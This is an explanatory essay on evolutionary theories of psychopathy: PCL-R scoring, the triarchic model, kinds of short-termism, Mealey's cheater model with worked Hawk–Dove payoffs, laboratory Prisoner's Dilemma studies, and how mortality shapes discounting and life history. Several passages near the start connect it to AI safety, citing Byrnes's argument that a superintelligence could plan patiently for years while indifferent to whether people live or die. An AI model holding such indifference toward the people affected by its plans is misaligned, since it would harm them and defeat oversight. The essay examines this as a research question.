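# Psychopathy as a fast life-history strategy, and whether an uncaring artificial agent would share its short-termism

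## What do psychopathy, short-termism and an evolved strategy mean?

Psychopathy is a set of personality traits that includes callousness (indifference to others' suffering, with little guilt or empathy), manipulativeness, impulsivity and antisocial conduct. The American psychiatrist Hervey Cleckley did much to shape the modern concept in *The Mask of Sanity* (1941). His patients seemed charming, calm and intelligent, but they felt no remorse, loved nobody and failed to follow any plan for their own lives.

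People who care little for others are often reckless with their own futures too. This is puzzling, because a person who feels nothing for others has nobody else to spend effort on and might be expected to look after himself well. It is unclear whether the first trait causes the second, whether something else causes both, or whether the two just happen to occur together in our species.

Some evolutionary theorists think natural selection favored callousness and impatience together, because in certain ancestral settings people with both traits left more descendants. The theory also matters to AI researchers, who want to know whether a machine with no concern for people would share the psychopath's poor foresight or plan patiently.

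### Measuring a graded trait

Psychopathy comes in degrees. *Is it good to be bad?* (Ene, Wong and Salali, 2022), a review of the evolutionary theories, recommends thinking of everyone as more or less psychopathic. On this view "psychopath", like "tall", describes people at one end of a continuum, and someone has to choose the cutoff. Most of the evidence now favours the continuum, though the older idea that psychopaths form a natural category is still debated, as *Emotional Processing in Incarcerated Men and Women* (2026) notes.

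Clinicians and prison services usually measure psychopathy with the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised (PCL-R), which the Canadian psychologist Robert Hare published in 1991. A rater interviews the person, reads the case file and gives each of 20 items a score of 0, 1 or 2, so totals run from 0 to 40. The usual cut-off for a diagnosis is 30, although *Social preferences and psychopathy in a sample of male prisoners* (2024) gives 25 as the European threshold.

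Eighteen of the items fall into two groups, described in Patrick's *Operationalizing the Triarchic Conceptualization of Psychopathy* (2010). Factor 1 covers interpersonal and emotional traits: charm, grandiosity, deceitfulness, manipulativeness, callousness, lack of remorse, shallow feeling and a habit of blaming others. Factor 2 covers impulsive and antisocial traits, with five items on lifestyle (impulsiveness, irresponsibility, proneness to boredom, living off other people and lack of long-term plans) and five on a record of aggression, delinquency and crime. The other two items, promiscuous sexual behaviour and many short marital relationships, count towards the total but, as Ene and colleagues point out, belong to neither factor. This is a small difficulty for theories that treat psychopathy as a way of getting mates.

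Factor 1 has eight items worth at most 16 points, and the two items outside both factors add at most 4. A score of 30 therefore requires at least ten points from Factor 2. Even a thoroughly callous and manipulative person cannot reach 30 if they plan carefully and stay out of trouble. Diagnosed psychopaths thus tend to be impulsive or antisocial partly because the checklist counts such conduct towards the diagnosis. This cannot be the only reason, because scores on the two factors also correlate moderately.

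Factor 1 mixes some things that look quite different up close, such as being unafraid and being cruel. Patrick, Fowles and Krueger (2009), in *Triarchic conceptualization of psychopathy*, proposed three traits instead:

- Boldness is social confidence, dominance, calm under pressure and a taste for the unfamiliar and dangerous.
- Meanness is weak empathy, contempt for others, exploitation and a sense of power from cruelty. Callousness belongs here.
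- Disinhibition is impulsiveness, weak restraint, hostility and difficulty in managing emotion.

In Patrick's mapping, Factor 1 captures meanness and some boldness, while Factor 2 captures disinhibition and some meanness. Patrick's online textbook chapter, Noba's *Psychopathy*, adds that a person must be high in disinhibition and also in boldness or meanness to be diagnosed as psychopathic, so weak restraint is again part of the definition. The model is now prominent, although *The Relation Between Psychopathy and Sexual Aggression* (2025) notes doubts about whether the questionnaire built for it divides into these three parts.

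Estimates of how common psychopathy is depend on the instrument used. *Prevalence of Psychopathy in the General Adult Population* (Sanz-García, Gesteira and colleagues, 2021) pooled 15 studies of 11,497 adults outside prisons and clinics and found a rate of 4.5%, with individual samples ranging from 0 to 21%. The rate was 1.2% in studies that used a version of the PCL-R and 5.4% in those that used other instruments, mostly self-report questionnaires. In the studies that reported the sexes separately, it was 7.9% for men and 2.9% for women. Among prisoners in the PCL-R's North American reference samples, 15.7% of men and 10.3% of women scored 30 or more.

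The 1.2% estimate is the one to compare with the prison rates, because both come from the same family of checklists. It is also close to the 1–3% that evolutionary writers usually quote. But its confidence interval runs from 0 to 3.7%, so "about one adult in a hundred" is a rough guess. Because psychopathy is a matter of degree, the estimate also depends partly on where Hare set the cutoff.

### Four kinds of short-termism

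From here on, short-termism means choosing in ways that neglect later consequences, whatever the cause. Patrick writes that highly disinhibited people live in the present moment and don't adjust to past experience or likely outcomes. At least four different things could produce this behavior, even though it looks like a single trait from outside.

One is steep delay discounting. All of us value a reward less the longer we must wait for it, and some people's valuations fall much faster than others'. Psychologists measure this by offering choices such as 100 dollars tomorrow or 1,000 dollars in ten years, an example from *Individual differences in decision-making* (2022), and varying the delay until the person switches. The answers yield a single number, *k*, usually through the formula

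*V* = *A* / (1 + *kD*)

where *A* is the amount, *D* the delay and *V* what the delayed amount is worth to the person now. Someone who finds the two offers equally attractive has a *k* of about 0.9 per year, because 1,000 / (1 + 0.9 × 10) = 100. An everyday case is a woman who cashes in her pension early, at a heavy penalty, to buy a car this summer. She may have thought it over for weeks. The measure is not pure, though: *Delay discounting and family history of psychopathology in children ages 9–11* (2023) points out that choices about money also vary with financial need, and a person who is behind on the rent has a perfectly good reason to take the 100 dollars.

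Weak inhibition is a failure to hold back. For example, a man goes into a meeting determined to keep quiet but insults his manager anyway. He may value the future normally, but he acts before he can choose to stay silent. In the laboratory, the corresponding mistake is a "commission error", in which a participant presses a button on a trial where they should do nothing.

Thrill-seeking is different again because the danger is part of the attraction. A motorcyclist who takes a mountain road at twice the speed limit for the feeling it gives him may have saved for three years to buy the motorcycle. Thrill-seeking is also hard to place in Patrick's scheme, where venturesomeness belongs to boldness, excitement seeking to meanness, and proneness to boredom to disinhibition, so a finding about "sensation seeking" could concern any of the three.

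Finally, indifference to punishment differs from discounting, though the two are easy to confuse. Suppose a driver pays her third speeding fine and drives home at the same speed because fines do not bother her. If the fine arrived at once, a steep discounter would slow down, but this driver would not. Noba's chapter reports something similar in children who have both callous, unemotional traits and conduct problems. They learn less readily from punishment and are less anxious and less reactive to stress.

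The evidence suggests that these four weaknesses are at least partly separate. Researchers have divided impulsivity in several ways, and *Using rodent data to elucidate dopaminergic mechanisms of ADHD* (2024) describes one scheme with five components and another with three. People's own reports of how impulsive they are relate only weakly to delay discounting. In *Identifying distinct profiles of impulsivity for the four facets of psychopathy* (2023), steeper discounting was modestly associated with all four facets (which come from splitting each factor in half), whereas commission errors were not reliably associated with them. Evidence that psychopathic people are impatient about money is therefore not yet evidence that they cannot stop themselves from speaking.

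### Fitness, adaptation and strategy

The evolutionary half of the vocabulary is smaller, but it misleads people more often.

An organism's fitness is its success in leaving descendants, relative to others in the population. Fitness is distinct from health and happiness, so a person who lives a short, violent life but leaves six surviving children can be fitter than one who lives a long, contented life and leaves one. Researchers cannot count human descendants over many generations, so they use proxies such as number of children and length of life.

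An adaptation is a trait that spread or persisted because it raised the fitness of the ancestors who had it. Its present effects don't matter to the definition. A taste for sugar is an adaptation even if it now does more harm than good. Likewise, a trait that brings people more children today may not be an adaptation. Some traits are by-products, which accompany an adaptation but did not themselves raise fitness. The red colour of blood is a by-product of haemoglobin, which carries oxygen and is red.

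"Strategy" is the easiest of these words to misread. Biologists use it for a pattern of growth or behaviour that natural selection can favour or eliminate. It implies no planning, so a plant that flowers early has a strategy. When theorists describe psychopathy as a strategy of deceit and manipulation for quick reproductive gain, they don't mean that psychopaths want children or have thought about reproduction. There are two main versions of this account. One treats the psychopath as a cheater, who takes the benefits of others' cooperation without returning them and does well only while cheaters are rare. The other treats psychopathy as a fast life history, meaning early reproduction and high mating effort at the expense of parenting, growth or long life, and links it to dangerous surroundings.

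Finally, biologists distinguish two complementary kinds of explanation for a trait. The proximate explanation is how the trait works in the body and brain, and the ultimate explanation is why it evolved. For example, people eat ripe fruit because it tastes sweet (proximate), and it tastes sweet because ancestors who sought out sugar got more energy (ultimate).

The same holds for psychopathy. Most people blink harder at a sudden noise if they are looking at a frightening picture. Noba's chapter describes a small study of male prisoners in which those who scored high on both PCL-R factors lacked this increase, which psychologists usually take as a sign of weak fear. The finding is about mechanism, and it would fit equally well if fearless exploiters had prospered in the evolutionary past or if they had not and something simply goes wrong in the development of certain brains.

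Keeping the two levels apart also removes an apparent contradiction. A person's planning horizon is proximate, since it is how far ahead he looks when he chooses, while fitness accumulates over a lifetime and beyond. So ancestors who hardly thought about next year could, in principle, have left more descendants than those who planned further ahead.

### The argument, step by step

The argument under examination has two premises and draws two conclusions from them:

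1. Psychopathy is an evolved strategy. Under at least some conditions, ancestors with these traits left enough descendants for selection to maintain the traits.
2. The strategy includes a short horizon. Taking quick gains and moving on was part of what made callous exploitation pay.
3. So the pairing of callousness with impulsivity in humans reflects the payoffs that our ancestors faced.
4. So an engineered agent without care for others need not be short-sighted, because those payoffs did not shape it.

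Steps 1 and 2 together make up the joint-selection hypothesis, which holds that selection favoured callousness and impulsivity together because they worked as one strategy. This is a stronger claim than saying that each trait was useful. Boldness and a strong stomach might both have helped our ancestors independently. The hypothesis requires that impatience helped callous people more than kind ones, or that callousness helped impatient people more than patient ones.

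Step 4 is meant to block an inference from the human case. Uncaring people are often rash and unreliable, so perhaps concern for others, or for their good opinion, helps any mind stick to a long plan, and a machine without such concern would be rash and unreliable too. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026; ASI stands for artificial superintelligence), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes instead expects systems that could found companies and run them for years while remaining indifferent to whether anyone lives or dies. He bases this on how planning systems search for actions that achieve their goals, not on the evolution of psychopaths.

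If step 4 is right, the pairing of psychopathy and short-termism in humans is no reason to think an uncaring but far-sighted machine is impossible. Step 4 is weaker than Byrnes's expectation, since an uncaring agent that "need not be short-sighted" could still turn out impulsive because of the rewards its engineers chose or the data it learned from.

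## How could natural selection maintain a minority of cheaters?

A trait that raises fitness usually spreads until nearly everyone has it, and a trait that lowers fitness usually dwindles away. Psychopathy seems to have done neither. If it is an adaptation, something must have favored it while it was rare and then stopped it from spreading further. The usual candidate is frequency-dependent selection, in which a trait's success depends on how common it is. Cheaters can do well when they are rare and most people are trusting, but as they become more common, people grow warier and there are fewer honest people to exploit.

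### The roving con man and Mealey's two routes

Harpending and Sobus (1987) gave an early version of this account in *Sociopathy as an adaptation*. (Much of this literature uses "sociopathy" to mean psychopathy.) Their cheater cannot go on deceiving the same people, so when he gets a bad name he moves to a place where nobody knows him. They also proposed a female counterpart, Briquet's hysteria, a pattern of promiscuity, dependency and attention-seeking. In a later text, which the blog essay *Is "sick" the right word?* (2015) quotes, they explained why the condition looks like an illness: "It is a psychopathology because of what sociopaths do to us".

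The psychologist Linda Mealey developed the idea into a full theory in *The Sociobiology of Sociopathy* (1995). She began by asking why people feel guilt and loyalty, which often put them at a disadvantage. The economists Robert Frank and Jack Hirshleifer had suggested that these emotions benefit people in the long run, because those who visibly feel them gain a reputation for being worth dealing with. But once people treat such feelings as a guarantee, anyone who can fake them can exploit that trust. Honest people get better at spotting fakers and fakers get better at faking, so Mealey expected cheating to survive at a low level. She listed five ways a population might maintain both honest people and cheaters, and thought two of them operate in humans.

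Primary sociopathy is the inherited kind. In Mealey's account, many genes contribute to the disposition, and primary sociopaths are at the far end of its distribution. They never acquire guilt, shame, love or empathy. They cheat for most of their lives, and frequency-dependent selection keeps them at a small, fairly constant share of every society.

Secondary sociopathy is a response to circumstances. People with a milder predisposition take up cheating if they grow up with erratic discipline, family violence, poverty or rejection by other children, and so have little chance of winning status or mates honestly. They have ordinary feelings, and their numbers rise and fall with these conditions.

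If this account is right, primary sociopaths should come from every social class, so a sociopath from a wealthy family should nearly always be a primary one. Where sociopathy becomes more common, most of the extra cases should be secondary. Mealey thought genes acting mainly in men matter less in secondary cases, so the gap between the sexes should narrow as sociopathy becomes more common. She cited survey data in which it did.

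### A stable 2%

Mealey described the balance between cheaters and cooperators in words. The numbers below are invented to make it easier to see. Suppose people meet in random pairs and score points that represent how many offspring they leave.

| | Meeting a cooperator | Meeting a cheater |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperator earns | 100 | 60 |
| A cheater earns | 101 | 11 |

Let *p* be the share of cheaters in the population. The average earnings are then

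cooperator: 100(1 − *p*) + 60*p* = 100 − 40*p*

cheater: 101(1 − *p*) + 11*p* = 101 − 90*p*

The two are equal when 50*p* = 1, or when cheaters make up 2% of the population. Both types then average 99.2.

The mix is stable because any departure from 2% corrects itself. If cheaters fall to 1%, they average 100.1 against the cooperators' 99.6, so they leave more offspring and their share grows. If they rise to 5%, they average 96.5 against 98, and their share shrinks. A cheater gains only one point over a cooperator from each victim but does very badly when it meets another cheater, which happens more often as cheaters multiply.

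The result depends mostly on the 60 points a cooperator gets when meeting a cheater. The cooperator loses 40 points but still gets far more than the 11 that a second cheater would have got. Game theorists call a game with this ordering Chicken, after the contest in which two drivers race towards each other. The one who swerves loses face, but if neither swerves they crash. Biologists call the same game Hawk–Dove. Applied to people, it assumes that two ruthless people who meet will do each other serious harm, while a cooperator who meets a ruthless person will accept a smaller loss.

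If a cooperator who meets a cheater earns 5 instead of 60, and the other payoffs stay the same, cooperators average 100 − 95*p* and cheaters always earn more, by 1 + 5*p*. Cheaters spread until no cooperators remain and everyone earns 11. This altered game is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which cheating earns more against both cooperators and cheaters. Random one-off meetings of this kind cannot maintain a minority of either type.

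Mealey based her argument on the Prisoner's Dilemma. In a commentary, *Prisoner's Dilemma, Chicken, and mixed-strategy evolutionary equilibria* (1995), the psychologist Andrew Colman objected that she had picked the wrong game and that a many-person version of Chicken would give the fixed proportion of cheaters she needed. Colman and Wilson (1997) built that version in *Antisocial personality disorder*. The objection weakens Mealey's choice of game more than her idea, because she was thinking of people who remember and shun known cheats, and repeated dealings can change how much cheaters gain.

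The example also shows that small changes in the payoffs can greatly change the stable share of cheaters. That share is the cheater's advantage against a cooperator (101 − 100 = 1), divided by the sum of that advantage and the cooperator's advantage against a cheater (60 − 11 = 49). Raising the 101 to 102 nearly doubles the share, to 3.9%, and raising it to 110 brings it to 17%. Colman and Wilson reported that "with suitable payoffs" their model matches the known prevalence of antisocial personality disorder, the psychiatric diagnosis they used. It does, but suitable payoffs would also match many other figures, and nobody has measured the payoffs of cheating for our ancestors. The match therefore shows that selection could hold cheaters at a low level, but isn't evidence that it did.

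*Separating the Hawks from the Doves* provides some evidence that people play Chicken as the theory predicts. Players in its experiment earned payoffs continuously through 120-second periods of the game, and when they all belonged to one population, their choices settled close to the predicted mix. However, they adjusted their behaviour as they played rather than inheriting a strategy.

Colman and Wilson recognised an ambiguity in the mathematics. A level of 2% could mean that two people in a hundred always cheat, or that everybody cheats in 2% of their dealings, and the equations are the same for both. They preferred the first reading because most people are not antisocial. They also noted that the process need not be genetic. If people copy whatever seems to work, locking up cheaters makes cheating more rewarding for those still free, so others start cheating and the proportion of cheaters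 gradually returns to its earlier level.

### Equal earnings, and nothing about patience

At the stable point, cheaters do only as well as everyone else. Both types average 99.2, which is less than the 100 everyone would earn if there were no cheaters. If psychopathic people turned out to have many more children than others (a question for a later section), that would suggest the trait is becoming more common.

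Cheaters can match cooperators in average reproductive success even if only a few prosper and many end up in prison or dead. When a critic said that Mealey's account made sociopathy "a risky business", she agreed and added that many psychopaths are "utter failures". The exchange appears in Stoltenberg, Hernandez Cruz and colleagues (1997), *Commentary on Linda Mealey (1995), The sociobiology of sociopathy*.

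The rule of equal earnings applies only to the primary, inherited kind of sociopathy. Suppose a boy with few prospects would earn 70 by competing honestly and 80 by cheating. He does better to cheat, but he still ends up far behind his neighbours. Mealey, borrowing a phrase from Richard Dawkins, called this making "the best of a bad job". Her theory is therefore compatible with secondary sociopaths leading miserable lives. To refute it on this point, a critic would have to show that they would have done better by being honest, which is very hard.

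The payoff table also leaves out time, and this gap matters more for the joint-selection hypothesis. A cheater who prepares a fraud for three years collects 101, the same as one who snatches a handbag on a whim. The payoffs would be the same for a minority of cold, careful embezzlers. Frequency dependence can therefore explain why exploitation is rare, but a theory in which exploiters are also impulsive needs a separate explanation for their impulsivity.

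### Where the impulsivity comes from

Harpending and Sobus partly explain the short-termism by having the cheater move from place to place. If people always turn against a cheat eventually, he gains little from cultivating any one friend, employer or wife. That would account for short relationships and restlessness. It accounts much less well for a man who can't stop himself from speaking out in a meeting, because a travelling swindler has good reasons to plan. He needs a convincing story, somewhere to go next, and the sense to leave before people compare notes.

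Our ancestors may not have been able to travel like this. *Sociopathy within and between small groups* (1995), a commentary on Mealey's article, argued that people in small ancestral groups lacked the mobility a con man needs. Mealey thought that roving between small groups could still sustain a few cheats. She had read in a textbook that antisocial personality is rare or unknown among the Inuit, the Hutterites and Israelis raised on kibbutzim. After checking the sources, she concluded that secondary sociopaths don't develop in such places and that primary ones leave. This may be true, and it would reconcile the theory with the low rates, but it isn't based on any count of the people who left.

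Mealey added a physiological argument, drawing on the psychologist Hans Eysenck, who held that some people inherit a nervous system that responds weakly to mild stimulation. They get bored at levels of stimulation that others find comfortable, so they seek excitement. They also react weakly to punishment, and Mealey argued that children who barely feel anxious about punishment do not learn guilt in the ordinary way. On this account, one inherited trait produces both thrill-seeking and a lack of conscience. She cited a review by Adrian Raine that found a large average difference in heart rate between antisocial and other people, 0.84 standard deviations across ten studies.

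The low-arousal explanation is proximate, so it leaves the evolutionary question open. If low arousal spread because it freed people from guilt, thrill-seeking could be a harmful side effect, and primary sociopaths might have left more descendants if they had sought fewer thrills. The joint-selection hypothesis is instead that recklessness made exploiting others more advantageous, and a slow heart rate is not evidence for or against this.

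Mealey also suggested a more direct link between missing emotions and short-termism. Without love, anxiety or guilt to hold them to a bargain, she wrote, primary sociopaths "remain free to continually play for the short-term benefit". On this view, social emotions partly substitute for foresight in most of us. We keep a promise because breaking it would feel bad, and only later benefit from being trusted.

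But this works only if the cheater has no other way to take the future into account. Someone who felt no guilt but could see that a good reputation would earn them money would keep the promise anyway. Mealey's policy proposals rely on this kind of calculation. She argued that society can deter primary sociopaths by making detection likely, because they weigh gains and losses accurately, but that the punishment must be swift, because their need for stimulation leaves them unable to act on distant consequences. So the lack of guilt does not produce the short horizon alone, and the nervous system is also a cause.

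Mealey found support in an experiment that Hare and Craigen published in 1974. Pairs of sociopaths took turns choosing among five options, each of which set an electric shock for the chooser and another for the partner. Most gave themselves the least pain possible and their partner the most. Because their partners did the same, both suffered more than if they had each accepted small shocks. Mealey interpreted this as a failure to consider anything beyond the present. A simpler reading is that the sociopaths expected their partners to hurt them whatever they did, in which case even a farsighted person would have lost nothing by minimizing his own pain. In a 1976 study by Widom, which Mealey also describes, sociopaths did not defect more than other people overall. But when they knew their partner's last move, they were much more likely to defect straight after a round in which both had cooperated.

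### Cheaters in the laboratory

Those early studies paired sociopaths with one another. Mokros and colleagues (2008) instead had 24 psychopathic male inpatients and 24 men from the general population play a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma against a computer. The patients defected more often, according to the summary in Balbuena, Kolla and Logan (2026), *Propensity to Punish in High Psychopathy may Promote Cooperation*.

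This fits the cheater account, but psychiatric inpatients differ from other men in many ways besides psychopathy. The computer also played tit-for-two-tats, a strategy that retaliates only after two defections in a row, so a player could defect every other round without being punished. A high rate of defection might therefore come from impatience, or from having worked out how lenient the opponent was.

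A 2013 study by Matthew Gervais and colleagues fits less well with the idea that cheaters are rash. Ellwood (2021) reported on it in *Subclinical psychopathy is associated with strategic social behavior*, an article for the psychology news site PsyPost. The participants were university students, and the game was again a Prisoner's Dilemma. Primary psychopathic traits were associated with defection in low-value relationships, those with partners who had little to offer in future. Telling a useful acquaintance from a useless one takes some thought about the future, and a person who pursued only immediate gain would have no reason to cooperate with either.

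For their own experiment, Balbuena and colleagues gave 448 male undergraduates a psychopathy questionnaire. They recruited 31 high scorers from the top quarter and 29 low scorers from the bottom quarter, and each played 40 rounds with a single partner. In each round, players earned 2.5 points each if both cooperated and 1 each if both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned 5 and the partner got nothing.

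The researchers expected high scorers to defect more, but found no reliable difference. High scorers' odds of defecting were 1.35 times those of low scorers, with a confidence interval from 0.74 to 2.47. After a round in which the partner had cooperated, high scorers defected 42% of the time and low scorers 45%. The groups differed more after a partner's defection, when high scorers retaliated 78% of the time and low scorers 68%. Total winnings were almost identical, at 73.5 and 74.0 points. In a statistical model that held the players' choices constant, high scorers earned about half a point more per round, with a penalty of about one point when both members of a pair were high scorers.

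This result supports only tentative conclusions. The students were not clinical psychopaths, and a point was worth one cent, so the typical player's 40 rounds earned him less than a dollar beyond the fixed payment. Still, the penalty for high scorers paired with each other is what frequency dependence requires. In an earlier experiment, which Balbuena and colleagues also describe, Martina Testori and colleagues varied the proportion of high scorers in groups and found that average cooperation fell as that proportion rose.

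Balbuena and colleagues then gave the students' habits to simulated players and let the more successful ones multiply. Low scorers averaged 80 points against low scorers and 74 against high scorers, while high scorers averaged 81 and 75 against the same opponents. High scorers thus did one point better against either type, so in a population of just these two types they would take over completely, which is again the Prisoner's Dilemma result. When the researchers added tit-for-tat, which cooperates at the start and then copies its partner's last move, it drove out both human types in all 50 runs. When they added a less reliable version of tit-for-tat, high scorers won all 50. The researchers suggest that their findings may explain why psychopathy persists, but the simulated high scorers either died out or took over, and never remained a minority.

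*Selfish risk-seeking can provide an evolutionary advantage* (Testori, Eisenbarth and Hoyle, 2022) reports another simulation, which used no human data. It created populations of 250 agents, a tenth of them selfish risk-takers and the rest generous and cautious, and ran them for 10,000 generations. Risk-takers gathered 80% of the resources available to them and contributed 20% of what they gathered to a common pot, but in most versions some died while gathering. Cautious agents gathered 50% safely and contributed all of it. The pot then grew by half, and all the agents shared it equally.

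With a death rate of 25%, selfish risk-takers ended up as roughly 85% of the population. When generous agents instead matched their giving to the previous generation's average, selfish risk-takers were still the majority at a death rate of 25%, but not at 50%. These results show that selfishness combined with risk-taking can thrive, but an 85% majority is a poor match for psychopathy, which affects only a minority.

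The simulation doesn't show whether the combination of selfishness and risk-taking was responsible, because it had no selfish cautious agents and no generous risk-takers. Testori and colleagues propose letting the two traits evolve separately in future work. A rough calculation with their numbers, ignoring the common pot, suggests what might happen. A selfish risk-taker keeps 80% of an 80% harvest, or 0.64 of what is available, and with a 25% death rate averages 0.48. A selfish cautious agent would keep 0.40, so the risk-taker does better. At a death rate of 50%, the risk-taker averages only 0.32 and the cautious agent does better.

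There is still a hint of joint selection here. In the basic version of the simulation, a generous agent gives away its whole harvest, so it would gain very little by risking its life for a bigger one. Only an agent that keeps its harvest would gain enough to justify the danger. The joint-selection hypothesis needs this kind of argument, but this one depends on generous agents keeping nothing for themselves, and it concerns physical risk, not impatience.

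### Objections to the cheater account

Crusio (1995), in *The sociopathy of sociobiology*, objected that Mealey had attached two different evolutionary mechanisms to what she treated as one continuum, which he thought logically impossible. In the worked example, there is room for cheaters to make up 2% of the population in total. If hard times push secondary sociopaths up to 3%, primary ones do worse than cooperators, and selection should thin them out rather than keep them at a constant level. Mealey's article contains a partial answer, which is that hard times enlarge the room for cheating and secondary sociopaths fill only the extra space. That could work if the secondary kind stopped multiplying at about the right moment, but she gave no calculation to show that they would.

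In her later replies, Mealey moved towards treating the primary and secondary types as different in kind, calling the primary type "psychopaths" and keeping "sociopaths" for the secondary. This eases the difficulty Crusio raised, but it partly abandons the continuum.

Critics also challenged the genetics. Scott Stoltenberg argued that heritability estimates mean little when genes and environment interact, as Mealey's own sources said they do, and that her model fails without them. She replied that the estimates filled about one page in ten of her evidence and that she had never based her case on them. Both overstate the matter. The inherited route does require cheaters' children to cheat more than other children, because otherwise cheaters' reproductive success could not change their share of the population. It doesn't require a precise heritability figure.

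Crusio returned to the subject in *The sociobiology of sociopathy* (2004), arguing that at least one alternative hypothesis explains Mealey's data equally well and that nobody can validate a theory without testing its rivals. One possible rival is that psychopathy is mildly harmful but persists because new mutations keep replacing the genes that selection removes. It would then also be rare, partly inherited and present in every society. Unlike this explanation, the cheater account predicts that cheaters prosper more where they are scarcer, but prevalence figures cannot test that prediction.

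Kent Bailey proposed in a 1995 commentary that the ancestral sociopath was less a cheater than a "warrior hawk", whose fearlessness and lack of mercy were advantageous in violence between groups. *Sociopathy within and between small groups* likewise suggested that such conflict may have provided a large niche for sociopaths throughout human history. This avoids the problem of mobility, since a warrior can stay at home between raids. But a good warrior must also be dependable to his own side, and psychopaths are notorious for exploiting the people closest to them. Their impulsiveness might also make them a liability on raids.

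The best-supported objection to frequency dependence is that biologists usually invoke it to explain distinct types, whereas psychopathy is a matter of degree. In bluegill sunfish, large males invest in growth and parental care, while small "sneaker" males mate quickly and leave. Ene and colleagues point out that there is little evidence of fixed cheater types in highly social species, and that genes seem to make people more or less vulnerable to psychopathy without determining whether they develop it.

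A defender can instead read the equations as describing a population in which everybody cheats now and then. Balbuena and colleagues prefer this reading, partly because their low scorers defected so often. At the stable point, cheating and cooperating both earn 99.2, so people earn the same on average however often they cheat. The model therefore determines how much cheating occurs in the population, but not who does it. It is compatible with a continuum from saints to psychopaths, but also with a population in which everyone is equally dishonest, so something else has to explain why people differ. Ene and colleagues look to development and think it more likely that selection shaped people to respond to the conditions they grow up in, as Mealey's secondary sociopaths do, than to follow a fixed strategy from birth.

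## Why would danger favour impatience, and impatience favour cheating?

The cheater model leaves out time, but theorists who treat psychopathy as a fast life history start with time. They argue that in dangerous places, ancestors who immediately took what they could get left more descendants than those who waited, and that people who don't wait have little to lose by cheating. Both are general claims about danger, time and cooperation, so they can be discussed without psychopathy for now.

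### A reward one may not live to collect

Suppose a person runs the same risk of dying every year. If the risk is 2%, the chance of surviving ten years is 0.98¹⁰, or 82%, so a benefit ten years away keeps 82% of its value. If the risk is 10%, the chance of surviving is 0.90¹⁰, or 35%, so the same benefit keeps only 35% of its value.

Suppose this person can have one field today or two fields in ten years. Waiting makes sense in the safer place, where the two later fields are worth 2 × 0.82, or about 1.6, fields today. They are worth only about 0.7 in the dangerous place, so it makes sense to take the single field there. Waiting stops being the better choice once the yearly risk rises above about 6.7%.

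Death is only one source of what biologists call collection risk, the chance that a delayed reward never arrives. Another animal may raid a food store, or a debtor may default. *A Computational Analysis of Aberrant Delay Discounting in Psychiatric Disorders* gives a general rule, which it credits to Sozou. If the reward has a constant risk *h* of vanishing per unit of time, an amount *A* after a delay *D* is worth

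*V* = *A* × e^(−*hD*)

This curve falls by the same fraction every year. Psychologists' standard formula, *A* / (1 + *kD*), falls steeply at first and then flattens. Uncertainty about the risk could explain the difference. A woman who thinks she is equally likely to live in the 2% place or the 10% place should discount by about 5% a year over the first ten years but only 3.4% over the next twenty, because anyone who lasts ten years is probably in the safer place. Sozou showed that one particular spread of possible risks produces the psychologists' formula exactly.

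Mortality is much too low to explain how impatient people are today. Mell, Baumard and André (2019), in *Time is money*, cite data from 53 countries in which people discounted rewards by 46% over a year, while the average risk of death was 0.148%. That risk accounts for about a third of one per cent of the discount. Even if our ancestors had a 10% chance of dying each year, this would justify a yearly discount of only 10%. Most of the discount might instead come from other risks that people won't receive a reward, such as theft and broken promises.

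Impatience does not simply rise with danger from person to person either. *Time preference and its relationship with age, health, and survival probability* (Chao et al., 2009) found high discount rates in South Africa both among people who thought they were very unlikely to survive and among those who thought they were very likely to.

Villmoare, Klein and colleagues suggest in *Evolutionary origins of temporal discounting* (2024) that impatience is often a mistake that natural selection has trouble correcting. They simulated a population of 500 agents that could evolve towards a small, near reward or a larger, more distant one. With any uncertainty about the distant reward, the population was extremely unlikely to reach it, even when it was worth far more. But the agents could not plan, and the population moved only through births and deaths. A mind that can work out the value of a distant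 reward isn't limited in this way.

### Does danger speed up life?

Life-history theory applies similar reasoning to whole lives. An organism has limited energy, and whatever it uses to reproduce now is unavailable for growth, repair or later offspring. In *Life History Theory and Evolutionary Psychology*, Del Giudice, Gangestad and Kaplan (2015) give the standard prediction that selection favours early maturity and reproduction packed into fewer years where adults often die of causes they can hardly avoid. This is the fast end of the life-history scale, which psychologists have tried to measure in people with questionnaires. The prediction goes back to the biologist George Williams, who argued in 1957 that higher adult mortality selects for faster ageing.

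In the simplest case, this is false. De Vries, Galipaud and Kokko (2023), in *Extrinsic mortality and senescence*, explain why with an imaginary bat and mouse. Both have five young at a time, but the bat has a 60% chance of surviving to each breeding season and the mouse has a 20% chance. If each species evolved a body that lasted for two breeding seasons instead of one, the average mouse's lifetime output would rise from 1 to 1.2 young, and the average bat's from 3 to 4.8. That is 20% more offspring for mice and 60% more for bats, as Williams would expect.

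But the bat population is also growing three times as fast. A bat born a season late joins a much larger population, so it and its descendants make up a smaller share of it. Delay is therefore three times as harmful to bats as to mice, which exactly cancels the advantage. In both species the durable body raises the rate of population growth by 17%, so selection favours it equally.

The same thing happens to the 82% and 35% above if the delayed benefit is a child. Suppose the population with a 10% death rate holds steady. If the safe population differs only in its death rate, it grows by 8.9% a year and is 2.34 times as large after ten years. A would-be parent there has an 82% chance of surviving to have a child in ten years, but that child would make up only 1/2.34 as large a share of the population as a child born now. Since 0.82 / 2.34 = 0.35, selection discounts the later child as steeply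 in the safe population as in the dangerous one.

*Evolutionary Ecology of Senescence and a Reassessment of Williams' 'Extrinsic Mortality' Hypothesis* (Moorad, Promislow and Silvertown, 2019) gives the general proof. Selection weights reproduction at age *x* by the chance of living that long, multiplied by e^(−*rx*), where *r* is the population's growth rate. An extra risk of death Δ at every age multiplies the chance of living to age *x* by e^(−Δ*x*). It also lowers *r* by Δ, which multiplies e^(−*rx*) by e^(Δ*x*), so the two changes cancel and the weight at each age stays the same.

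No population can grow like the bats for long, so it matters how crowding stops the growth. De Vries and colleagues simulated ten kinds of population regulation. In each, a slow type that never aged competed with a fast type that aged but had more young. The results fell into three groups.

| What crowding does | What extra danger favours | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Reduces births or the survival of the young | Faster lives | Adults can enjoy a durable body only if danger spares them |
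| Reduces survival equally at all ages | Neither | Fewer deaths from crowding offset the extra deaths from danger |
| Reduces the survival of adults | Slower lives | Danger thins the crowd, which helps older adults most |

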